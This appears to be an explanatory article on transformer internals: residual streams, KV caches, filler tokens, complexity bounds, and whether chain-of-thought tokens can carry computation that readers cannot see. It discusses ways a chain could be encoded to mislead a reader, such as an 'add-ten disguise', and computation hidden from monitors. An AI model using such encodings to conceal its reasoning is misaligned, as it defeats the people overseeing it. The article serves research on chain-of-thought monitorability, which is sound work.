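# Can a transformer's chain-of-thought tokens carry hidden computation?

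## What happens inside a transformer as it writes a chain of thought?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. On hard questions, current models usually write a chain of thought first, which is a sometimes very long run of tokens between the question and the final answer that mostly looks like a person's working notes. The network does its computation on long lists of numbers, and each round of computation outputs only one token. People who supervise AI systems by reading their chains of thought therefore have reason to ask how much computation a model can do that they can't see, and whether the choice, order or mere presence of the tokens can help carry it. The answers depend on how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language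 models.

### One token's way through the network

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 61 layers and represents each token by a vector of 7,168 numbers. The model first looks up each token in a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts the number of rows at 129,280. A token's row is its embedding, so a dot has the same embedding wherever it occurs.

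The vector then passes through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. After any layer, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the sum of what the layers so far have added. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time.

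Attention needs three further vectors at each position, and the model computes all three from the residual stream *x* by multiplying it with matrices that it learned in training: a query *q* = *W*<sub>Q</sub>*x*, a key *k* = *W*<sub>K</sub>*x* and a value *v* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*x*. To update position *i*, an attention head compares the query at *i* with the keys at *i* and at every earlier position *j*, and turns the matches into weights *A*<sub>ij</sub> that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values,

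*r*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>

and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the result to the stream at *i*. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from; values settle what arrives. DeepSeek-V3 runs 128 such heads side by side in every layer. No position ever draws on a later one, so the vectors at tokens already on the page do not change as the text grows.

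If one dot follows "What is the capital of Peru?" and another follows "What is 5 × 6?", both enter the first layer with identical embeddings. They leave it with different vectors because attention has mixed in values from different questions, and later layers compute on that difference. The vector at a dot may therefore have little to do with the dot itself. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings mostly occupy a fairly small share of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to store other information. That information persists until another layer deletes it.

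After the last layer, a second table converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. One run from embedding to probabilities is called a forward pass. The software appends the new token to the text, and the next forward pass starts from that token's embedding. No later position can read the final vector, which holds 7,168 numbers. The sampled token is one choice out of 129,280, so it carries at most 17 bits.

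### What the model keeps between tokens

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as *S*<sub>k+1</sub> = *S*<sub>k</sub> ⊕ *M*(*S*<sub>k</sub>), where *S*<sub>k</sub> is the text so far, *M* is one forward pass plus the sampling step, and ⊕ means "append". Each pass could recompute the vectors at every earlier position from the text, but that would be wasteful. In practice, the software keeps a KV cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in every layer.

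Levy and colleagues point out that the model can recompute everything in its cache from the tokens. With the same weights, the same text produces the same cached vectors, so the cache cannot hold hidden information that varies while the text stays the same. But someone reading the text still cannot see the vectors or the computation that produced them.

The same paper compares the transformer to a person who stands before a whiteboard with a problem on it and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person may read the board and add a single word. The analogy accurately shows what has to survive on the board, but it leaves out some of the information a transformer can use. At every layer, a new pass also has access to intermediate results from all the earlier positions, as if the person could glance at the half-finished sums from previous intervals. Only some of those results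 can reach a given part of the computation, as a small grid shows.

### Upwards and rightwards

Suppose a model with three layers is processing four positions of text, and it computes a useful result, such as a subtotal, in layer 2 at position 2. The table shows where that subtotal can go. Columns are positions, rows are layers, and information enters each column at the bottom.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
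|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | never | yes | yes | yes |
| Layer 2 | never | subtotal arises here | only through a written token | only through a written token |
| Layer 1 | never | never | only through a written token | only through a written token |

Attention in layer 3 reads layer 2's output at its own position and all earlier ones, so the subtotal that layer 2 produces at position 2 can reach layer 3 at any later position. Layer 2 at position 3 can't read the subtotal directly, because it reads only layer 1's output. The subtotal can get there only if it passes through the remaining layers at position 2, is written into the sampled token, and enters layer 1 at position 3 as part of the input.

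Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) drew the grid this way in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and called the chain of thought "the only way that information can flow down from later to earlier layers". This restriction makes real models get some questions wrong. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments on two-step questions, such as "Where was the author of *Emma* born?", that a model has to answer without writing out any steps. Biran and colleagues found that many failures occurred because the network resolved the first step in too late a layer. They could correct such failures by rerunning the computation with the late result placed in an earlier layer. Yu and colleagues added a mechanism that lets lower layers reuse higher-layer information from other positions, and accuracy rose substantially. Both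 fixes add a route from later to earlier layers that the ordinary design lacks.

The grid has a serial depth and a parallel width. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Information can travel from the bottom of column 1 to the top of column 4 by ten routes, and each has three steps, one per layer. Parallel width is the amount of work that can happen side by side at the same depth. It grows with the number of columns, so four positions give twelve cells and a hundred give three hundred, but the grid is still three steps deep. Writing a token increases the serial depth, because information that leaves at the top and comes back in at the bottom passes through three more layers.

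Counting layers is a rough measure of depth because layers differ in what they contain. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations along the longest path that does not pass through a token or some other interpretable step. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log<sub>2</sub>*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. The bound grows logarithmically because a network can sum *T* numbers by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the computation is about 131,000 times as wide as for a single token, but the bound on its depth is 11,662, only 3% higher.

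Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the measure and applied it to open models. Depth tracked the number of layers closely, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly over recent years. By their measure, a model that reasons in text has no more depth over a whole response than in one forward pass at full length, because every route from the top of one pass to the bottom of another goes through a sampled token. They count a token as a readable step if the model first learned it from human-readable data, even if later training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish. They chose this definition so that developers can determine a model's depth before training it. The measure therefore bounds how much serial computation can happen between one token and the next, but doesn't establish what the tokens mean.

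Some designs avoid this limit. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its final vector back in as the next input without sampling a token, so depth accumulates with every such step. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token, which makes each column of the grid taller. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had used looping in its GPT-6 Astra model, along with a reply from OpenAI researchers that the company had limited the technique. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do. On his account, the rule of the grid still holds for the taller columns. The rule would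 fail if early rounds of the loop could read cache entries that later rounds had written at previous positions, which some looped designs allow. The discussion below concerns ordinary transformers unless it mentions another kind.

### Why models write long chains

Much of the appeal of a chain of thought is that it adds computational depth. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) credit the technique to Nye and colleagues, who called it a "scratchpad" in 2021, and to Wei and colleagues, who introduced the present name in 2022. Their intuition is that a model can use each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, something it computes, stores and computes on again. Pan and colleagues report attention heads in trained networks that fit this description. These "iteration heads" attend to tokens the model wrote earlier and carry interim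 results forward. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5".

At first, users got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt, but developers now train models to write them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to produce models that can write a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reward typically depends on the final answer. It shapes the chain only indirectly, through the chain's contribution to that answer, much as it shapes the network's internal vectors. Models start with a strong tendency to use words as people do, because they learned from human text, but rewarding correct answers does not specifically reinforce that tendency.

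Korbak and colleagues claim only that on tasks with enough serial steps, some of the information has to pass through the chain, and they grant that people might not be able to understand it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves the same point. When a chain raises accuracy above what a model could achieve without one, the chain's tokens must build on one another over many steps, but this doesn't guarantee that a reader can follow them.

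### Three claims about hidden computation

"The tokens carry hidden computation" can mean at least three things, and one arithmetic problem is enough to distinguish them. Solving (3 × 4 + 5 × 6) × 2 − 7 = 77 takes five operations. The two products can be computed in parallel, but the addition, the doubling and the subtraction each need the previous result, so the longest sequence has four steps. Suppose the three-layer model in the grid has to solve this problem, and each of its cells can perform one operation. Real layers do far more than this, and real models use shortcuts. Suppose also that no work happens before the last position of the question. That position has only three cells, one per layer, so the model cannot finish all four steps there.

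One claim is that tokens carry information through the model's choice of which token to write. With its three cells the model computes 12, 30 and 42, and writes "42". The next pass starts from that token, doubles it in layer 1 and subtracts 7 in layer 2 to get the answer. Here the token means what it appears to mean, but it doesn't have to. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that writes every number ten too high and subtracts the ten when it reads the number back. Such a model would write "52" and still get the right answer, but anyone checking the working would think it was wrong.

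The claim that a sequence of tokens shapes a model's internal states is different from the claim that those states hold results no token shows. Suppose a model writes "12 30" and then "77". At the position of "30", layer 1 adds the two numbers to get 42, layer 2 doubles this to 84, and layer 3 subtracts 7 to get 77. None of the written tokens is misleading, but the text leaves out 42 and 84, a good part of the calculation. Those results exist as vectors at one position, and the vectors depend on the question and both written numbers.

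The last claim is that extra positions give the model more cells to compute in, whatever tokens they hold. If the model writes a single dot, the last position of the question computes 3 × 4 in layer 1 while the dot's position computes 5 × 6. Layer 2 at the dot then adds the results, and layer 3 doubles the sum to 84. If the question stopped at "× 2", the model would succeed with this one meaningless dot and fail without it. But the question goes on to a subtraction, which needs a fourth layer. Even a thousand dots would not supply it, as long as the model follows the order of the sum, because dots add positions but no layers.

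A token in an ordinary chain of thought, such as "42", can name a number, alter the vectors at every later position and add a column of computation, all at once. To separate these effects, experimenters replace the written steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots fixed in advance. This removes the information in the choice of token but keeps the extra positions where the model can compute. Any accuracy the model gains over answering immediately must therefore come from computation that the text does not show.

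## What can a sequence of tokens carry that a single token cannot?

Two arguments about hidden computation rest on the same correct description of the transformer but reach very different conclusions. One argument is that a model can pass very little information from one forward pass to the next, because each pass ends in a single token, which carries at most 17 bits. The other is that this token hardly matters, because the cache gives every later position access to information-rich vectors from all the earlier ones. The disagreement is over what counts as carrying information.

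### What one token is worth

A token chosen from a vocabulary of *V* options carries at most log<sub>2</sub>*V* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. For DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary, the limit is 16.98 bits. The residual vector behind that choice has 7,168 numbers, which take up 114,688 bits of memory at 16 bits each, a common storage format. The model would therefore need about 6,750 tokens to write out one such vector.

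Both figures are upper limits, and the real quantities can be far lower. A token carries the full 17 bits only if every entry in the vocabulary was equally likely. A token that had probability *p* carries −log<sub>2</sub>*p* bits, so a word chosen from two equally likely options carries one bit, and a word that the model was 99% certain to write carries 0.014 bits. Grammar or context makes many words in ordinary text nearly certain, so the average is a small fraction of 17 bits per token.

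The figure for the vector is also misleading because it is based on how many different vectors the memory could hold, while information depends on how many the model can actually produce. A vector straight from the embedding table takes up 114,688 bits, but it can only be one of 129,280 rows, so it carries no more information than the token that selected it. In later layers, the vector at position *n* can depend on all *n* tokens so far. There are *V*<sup>n</sup> texts of that length, so the vector can carry at most about 17*n* bits. The number of possible texts doesn't reach the number of patterns one vector can store until about 6,750 tokens.

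Information in this sense, introduced by the mathematician Claude Shannon, can be a poor guide to usefulness. Suppose a chain of thought reads "12 + 30 =" and the model is 99% certain to write "42" next. The token then carries only 0.014 bits, although every later step may depend on it. Shannon's measure counts only what could not have been worked out from the earlier text, even with unlimited time. But the first layer at the next position has no earlier layer to do the addition for it. Without the token, the sum could be any of the ninety two-digit numbers, so the token gives that layer 6.5 bits. The 17 bits are therefore best understood as a limit on how much of its computed results the top of the network can pass to the bottom in one step.

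### Counting the paths through the cache

The cache is a much wider channel, though it leads only to higher layers. A writer who goes by Janus has argued strongly for its importance. According to the summary that vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, gives of the argument, transformers have two "information highways", with the residual stream running up through the layers and the keys and values running across positions. Information can take its steps up and its steps to the right in any order, so between two points that lie *m* positions and *n* layers apart there are

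C(*m* + *n*, *n*) = (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!)

paths. With *m* = 2 and *n* = 1 the formula gives three, which is easy to check. The information can go up at once and then two positions right; or right, up and right again; or two positions right and then up. The ten routes through the three-layer grid are the same count with *m* = 3 and *n* = 2, since three layers have two steps up between them. For 1,000 positions and the 60 steps between DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, the formula gives about 10<sup>99</sup>.

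Janus concludes that a language model can, in principle, look back on its own earlier internal states, contrary to what some people say. The architecture does permit this, but the number of paths adds little support for the conclusion.

All the paths between two points start at the same vector and end at the same vector. If the first vector distinguishes only between "yes" and "no", at most one bit can reach the second, whether there are three paths or 10<sup>99</sup>. Extra paths may make transmission more reliable, but they don't raise this limit.

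The model runs each cell once, on the combined total of everything that reaches it, rather than computing each path separately. A stretch of 1,001 positions in a 61-layer model therefore takes 61,061 cell computations, however many paths run through it. The paths are like the terms produced by multiplying out (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>)(*a*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)… with sixty brackets. There are more than a billion billion terms, but someone who adds up each bracket first, as the model in effect does, needs only 60 additions and 59 multiplications. Every path also goes up through the same number of layers, so having more paths does not make the computation deeper.

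It matters more which layers can use which results. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes a trade-off. Later layers can read more heavily processed results from previous positions, but fewer layers remain to use them. For example, a result from layer 55 of DeepSeek-V3 can first be read in layer 56, so only the last six layers at any later position can build on it.

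Transformers are built this way so that training can process many tokens in parallel. Because layer 1 never uses layer 55's output, the software can run layer 1 on every token of a training text at once, then layer 2 on every token, and so on. The design looks wasteful when a model is generating text, since layer 55's results for earlier tokens are already in memory when layer 1 starts on the next token. But as nostalgebraist points out, the token-by-token mode carries out exactly the same computation as the parallel mode.

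Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, measured how much models improve when earlier layers can use the output of deeper ones. They left the weights of several open models unchanged and trained a small add-on that takes what deeper layers have added to the residual stream and writes it into earlier layers. Average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.1 to 2.3 points, and by 4.7 points on questions that require combining several facts. Most of the gain remained when the add-on passed this information only to later tokens. The upper layers of ordinary transformers therefore compute some results that the lower layers could use.

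### The same text with a different cache

In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues tested whether later positions can pick up something from the cache that the text doesn't reveal. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, and nine concepts such as cats, death and programming. For each concept, they found a direction in the residual stream by comparing the model's vectors on prompts about the concept with those on neutral prompts. They added that direction to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a user's message and a preset reply. Then they stopped adding it, left the altered cache in place and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the model's answers had to come from the cached vectors.

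Without any preparation, the model almost always answered no, and the injection raised the probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average. When the first message included a document with Janus's argument and the abstract of a paper on introspection, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. With meaningless Latin text of the same length, it reached only 4.8%. Answers to control questions shifted only slightly towards "yes", so the injection had not simply made the model agreeable. The effect also depended heavily on the document's wording. With a poetic document about salience and attention, the injection lowered the probability of "yes" from 46.9% to 30.2%.

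The team also gave the model a list of the nine concepts and looked for the injected one in the model's middle and late layers using the logit lens, which converts an internal vector directly into scores for vocabulary tokens. Perfect identification would give log<sub>2</sub>9 = 3.17 bits, and they recovered 1.36 bits at the layer where the signal was clearest. This is far less than 114,688, but it measures information that later layers could use, all of which came through the cache.

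vgel and colleagues conclude that the cache works as a persistent hidden state within a conversation. Levy and colleagues maintain that the tokens are the only thing that persists. The two teams agree on the mechanics: both accept that a system can either store the cache or recompute it from the text. The injection breaks this link between text and cache. If someone threw the altered cache away and ran the same text through the model again, the ordinary cache would come back without the cat.

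So a model on its own cannot keep that kind of secret. Suppose a user asks it to think of a number from 1 to 10 without writing it down. If some vector in the cache favours 7, it favours 7 in every conversation with the same text, apart from rounding errors, and a researcher with the weights and the text could in principle find that out. The number could vary between conversations only if it depended on the random draws that select tokens, and the outcome of a draw enters the network only as a token.

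The experiment supports half of Janus's case, that later positions can use information in earlier vectors that the words at those positions do not show. The other half requires ordinary processing to put useful information in those vectors.

### Work that adds no information

The text determines everything in an unaltered cache, just as a maths problem determines its solution, but finding the solution still takes work. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes, and the number itself contains all the information needed to find them. Someone who learns that one of them is 83 gains no information in Shannon's sense, but can now find the other with a single division.

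The same distinction explains how blank tokens could help. If a developer decides in advance that exactly a hundred dots will follow every question, the dots carry log<sub>2</sub>1 = 0 bits, so a reader learns nothing from them, with or without the question. In DeepSeek-V3, however, they add a hundred columns of 61 cells, and all 6,100 cells can draw on the question. If the cells at different dots tested different possible divisors of 8,051, a later position could read the successful result from a cached vector. The cache would then deliver results that the text does not contain, as Janus says, even though the text determines everything in the cache, as Levy and colleagues say.

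For this to work, the dots have to come after the question, because a token cannot attend to later ones. The dots also have to be fixed. If the model could choose when to stop, it could use the number of dots as a signal, and a count from 1 to 100 can carry up to 6.6 bits. If each dot could be one of two kinds, a hundred of them could carry 100 bits. A hundred tokens from DeepSeek-V3's full vocabulary could carry up to 1,698 bits, so a long chain can pass on a result far too large for one token.

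Such a chain need not show a reader all the computation behind it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, one multiplies the first by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, and adds up the products. The sixth number is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42. A program that writes down each number, and reads the list back before computing the next, doesn't write down these five products. Another program could work out two numbers per round and write only the second, leaving 1, 5 and 42. It would have to recompute the missing numbers each time, but it would still get the right answer.

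With the add-ten disguise, the page would read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The disguise loses no information, because different numbers still look different, but it requires an extra addition for every number written and an extra subtraction for every number read. Levy and colleagues suggest that this kind of extra computation might keep language models close to ordinary meanings. A model has learned from enormous amounts of text in which words have their usual meanings, and an elaborate private code would either go against that training or use up computation. This is a hypothesis, and whether real models use such codes is a question for experiments.

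### Which internal states can text reach?

Levy and colleagues write that tokens can in principle encode arbitrary computation, then ask how far this is true. Part of the answer comes from counting the possible sequences. After a given question, *n* further tokens can form at most *V*<sup>n</sup> sequences, where *V* is the vocabulary size, and each sequence produces one particular set of internal vectors. For DeepSeek-V3, that makes 129,280 possible states after one token and about 16.7 billion after two. By writing tokens, the model can select one of these states, but it can't set the 7,168 numbers in a vector individually.

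The entries on the list are almost certainly all different. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, no two texts give a transformer the same vector at their last token. Such a map is called injective. The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because a transformer's components are smooth in a strong sense, this function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing on it. The paper rules out the first case by showing how to construct weights that separate the two texts. It then proves that ordinary training cannot move the weights onto the thin set in any finite number of steps.

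They also searched for collisions in real models and found none among 100,000 texts, which make about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The theorem treats the entries of a vector as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Possible texts longer than about 6,750 tokens outnumber the distinct vectors DeepSeek-V3 can represent with 16-bit entries, so some of them must share a vector, though nobody is likely to come across such a pair.

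The text determines the vectors and the final vector identifies the text, so neither contains information that the other lacks. To recover the text, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that needs the vectors at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered a hundred 20-token prompts without a mistake, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every token of shorter prompts from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights reduced to four bits each, which is one more reason not to equate the number of bits used to store a number with the information it carries. The last vector alone would be enough in principle, but the team left an efficient method for using it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026)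 also treats the problem as one of efficient computation, because only one text can be correct.

Different texts produce different internal states in a model, but most possible states can't be produced by any text. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that adding a steering vector to a model's internal states, much as vgel and colleagues did with the cat, almost surely produces a state that no text can. Someone could choose a vector that exactly reproduces a state from another prompt, but the match would almost surely fail at the next token. In tests on three open models, Mishra and colleagues found no text that reproduced the steered states. The injected concepts therefore very probably put Qwen into states that no conversation could have produced, which makes it harder to infer what the model can read from its ordinary states. The proof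 covers only exact matches, so a text might still produce a state close enough to have much the same effect.

A single token can select fewer continuations than a freely chosen vector can. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares ordinary tokens with soft prompts, which replace a token's embedding with any vector the developer chooses. If a model is deterministic and has a vocabulary of *V* tokens, one token at the start of a text can lead to at most *V* different continuations. The paper constructs a small transformer in which one vector can select any of the *V*<sup>N</sup> continuations of length *N*. The vector encodes the desired tokens as fractions, and the network outputs those tokens in order. With a real model, LLaMA-7B, the researchers got 24,426 different continuations by trying each of its 32,000 tokens, and at least 46,812 by varying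 one vector.

The gap grows when one token must determine the answers to many questions. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, and a fixed token at the start can select only three of them. This limit doesn't apply to a chain of thought, because the model writes a new chain for each question.

Even free vectors cannot make a trained model do just anything. Petrov and colleagues considered prefix-tuning, in which a developer chooses the vectors at the first few positions separately for every layer. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, an extra position takes a share from all the others without changing their proportions. If a head gave two words weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the prefix now takes half of its attention, the words get 0.3 and 0.1. For a prefix of one position with value *v*<sub>0</sub>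 and weight *A*<sub>i0</sub>, the head's output *r*<sub>i</sub> becomes

*r*<sub>i</sub>′ = *A*<sub>i0</sub>*v*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *A*<sub>i0</sub>)*r*<sub>i</sub>

The prefix only pulls the output towards one constant vector in that layer. Petrov and colleagues showed the consequence in a small transformer they had trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining all the weights taught it to sort in descending order, but with prefix-tuning the output was not sorted at all.

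This result applies only partly to a chain of thought. If the inputs to the layer stay the same, the extra positions again don't change the proportions of attention among the existing ones. But the chain comes after the question, so the values at its positions can depend on the question, whereas *v*<sub>0</sub> is the same for every problem. The layer's changed outputs then feed into the layers above, where they can alter what the heads attend to.

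How a model responds to tokens depends on its training. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network learned to predict flips of coins that could have any bias. The researchers then wanted it to predict flips that came from one of just two known coins. No prefix can make the network do this optimally, and in their experiments soft prefixes improved its predictions but did not make them optimal. Training had fixed how each new input changes the network's internal state, and prefixes could only work through those changes, whereas altering the weights gave the researchers more freedom.

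Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, extend the counting argument to prompts of any length. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*<sup>10</sup> possible ten-token prompts and *V*<sup>100</sup> possible hundred-token answers, so for any given model and question, no ten-token prompt can produce nearly all of those answers; each prompt yields at most one. When the prompt is long enough compared with the question and the answer, the model's output hardly depends on the question. They also prove that a designer who knows the questions in advance can choose a transformer's weights so that, for any set of answers up to a given length, some prompt produces those answers. Which answers a prompt can produce therefore depends heavily on the network that reads it.

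A model can compute something useful without reaching every internal state, just as programs run on ordinary computers whose memory holds only a finite number of patterns. The tokens need to select states from which the later layers reach the right result. Training has to find such tokens, which can be very hard, and a model may never learn to write a useful sequence even when one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt for a given transformer and task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. The proof covers the worst case and concerns prompts supplied from outside, so it does not rule out that training finds good chains for particular tasks.

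## Which computations can blank tokens support, and which need chosen tokens?

Blank tokens such as dots give a model more positions to compute in, while tokens the model chooses also let it send results back to its first layer. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, describes fairly precisely what each kind of token makes possible. Its theorems concern the problems a transformer could solve, for questions of every length, if its weights were set perfectly.

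### Four classes of problems

In this setting, a problem is a yes-or-no question about a string of *n* symbols, and a circuit is a network of simple gates that answers it. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each *n*. The family has polynomial size if the size of its circuits grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

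AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Apart from NOT, all these gates can take any number of inputs.

Parity, the problem of telling whether a row of bits has an odd number of ones, is in TC0. For a row of *n* bits, the circuit starts with *n* gates, and gate *j* outputs 1 if the row has at least *j* ones. (A majority gate can do this if it is given some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1.) For the row 10110, the first three gates output 1 and the last two output 0. A final gate adds these outputs with alternating signs, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the total is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The circuit's depth is the same for any number of bits. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits can't solve parity.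 TC0 also includes multiplying and dividing long numbers.

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a polynomial number of steps. One example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output from a written description of the circuit and its inputs. A program can work through the gates in order, but the circuit may be very deep, with each gate depending on the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that if TC0 circuits could solve this problem, they could solve every problem in P. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026), a survey, still lists it as an open question.

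P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with no separate limit on depth. It contains all of P and also some problems that no program can solve, because each input length can have its own circuit and the circuits need not follow a common rule. For example, suppose the answer for every input of length *n* is yes if the *n*th computer program halts and no otherwise. For each length, a tiny circuit that always outputs the same answer is enough, but no general method can determine which answer is right.

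### Why blanks stay within TC0

A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0 as long as the number of blanks it reads is polynomial in the length of the question. The usual proof, which Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, replaces every part of every layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Attention is the hardest part to replace because averaging over many positions takes majority gates. The number of layers does not grow with the question, so the depth of the circuit doesn't either. Blanks make the circuit wider, but its size remains polynomial.

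The proof assumes that the model stores each number with about log *n* bits, enough to number the positions and average over them. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits. If the number of bits is constant, a transformer eventually loses the ability to count and can solve only problems in AC0. Li and colleagues point out that this can matter at ordinary lengths. Llama 2 reads up to 4,096 tokens, but its 16-bit format has no number between 256 and 258, so it can't spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens.

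*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves the harder result that blanks let a transformer solve every problem in TC0. The proof translates the problem into logic, using a 1990 result by Mix Barrington, Immerman and Straubing that TC0 contains exactly the problems expressible in a certain formal language. Formulas in this language can test which symbol is at a position, compare positions, and include the quantifiers "some position", "every position" and "most pairs of positions". The transformer uses each blank to check one case of such a formula.

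A transformer can use blank tokens to check, for example, the claim that most pairs of positions in a string hold the same letter. The string "aab" has nine ordered pairs, including each position paired with itself, so the model gets nine blanks. The model uses each blank's place in the row to compute which pair to check there. If blanks and positions are both numbered from 0, for instance, dividing 5 by 3 gives 1 with remainder 2, so blank 5 corresponds to positions 1 and 2, the second and third in the string. Attention then fetches the letters at those positions, "a" and "b", and the MLP records that they differ. The model checks the other pairs at the same time, each at its own blank. A later layer averages the nine results. Five pairs match, and 5/9 is more than half, so the claim is true.

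On an input with *n* positions, a formula that refers to *k* positions needs *n*<sup>k</sup> blanks, one for each way to assign positions to its *k* variables. To check whether some position *i* makes a statement true, each blank attends to all the blanks that agree with it on the other variables and averages their results. If at least one of the *n* cases is true, the average is at least 1/*n*, so the model checks whether it is above 1/(2*n*). To check whether every position makes the statement true, the model checks whether the average is above 1 − 1/(2*n*), which happens only if all *n* cases are true. Each level of the formula takes one layer, which uses the results from the layer below. For the same formula, a longer input therefore needs more blanks but no more layers.

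The proof needs all the blanks to exchange results, but in a language model a blank can't attend to later ones. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by adding a block of blanks for each layer, so that every block can read all of the previous one. They also assume a simplified attention, in which each head attends only to the positions with the highest score and divides its weight equally among them. Ordinary attention can approximate this for questions of a given length, but the approximation fails as the questions get longer. Finally, they change the standard design slightly so that each layer can select part of the residual stream before rescaling it.

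The number of blanks quickly becomes impractical. With three variables and a question of 1,000 tokens, the proof requires a billion blanks. Even with two variables, a question of about 360 tokens would require enough blanks to fill Gemma 3 27B's context window, not counting the extra blocks.

### Extra width and extra depth

The theorem shows what a transformer can do with blanks, but leaves open whether it could do the same without them. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, settled this for models with constant precision whose vectors grow only in proportion to log *n*. Such models can solve only some of the problems in AC0 without blanks, but can solve all of them with polynomially many blanks.

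In their construction, each blank represents a gate or a wire of an AC0 circuit, and the position embeddings specify which one. Two transformer layers run each circuit layer. The first copies the results so far to the wire blanks, and the second combines them at the gate blanks. London and Kanade also proved that some problems need the blanks. A circuit whose size is some fixed power of *n* can simulate any of these transformers that has no blanks, but some AC0 problems need larger circuits. The proof lets the designer choose new weights for each question length. When a simple rule must generate the weights, they could prove only that blanks help with a fixed number of layers and a number of blanks that grows faster than any polynomial.

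With about log *n* bits of precision, London and Kanade also found that blanks let a transformer solve every problem in TC0, but they could not prove that the blanks are necessary. A proof would have to show that some problem in TC0 is too hard for a transformer without blanks. The known lower bounds are too weak for this, because they only show that some problems need circuits with slightly more than *n* wires. A circuit that imitates a transformer already has at least *n*² wires, since attention compares every position with every other.

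Li and colleagues showed that transformers can also solve every problem in TC0 without blanks if their vectors can grow polynomially with *n*. Blanks therefore let a model with short vectors solve the same problems as one with much longer vectors.

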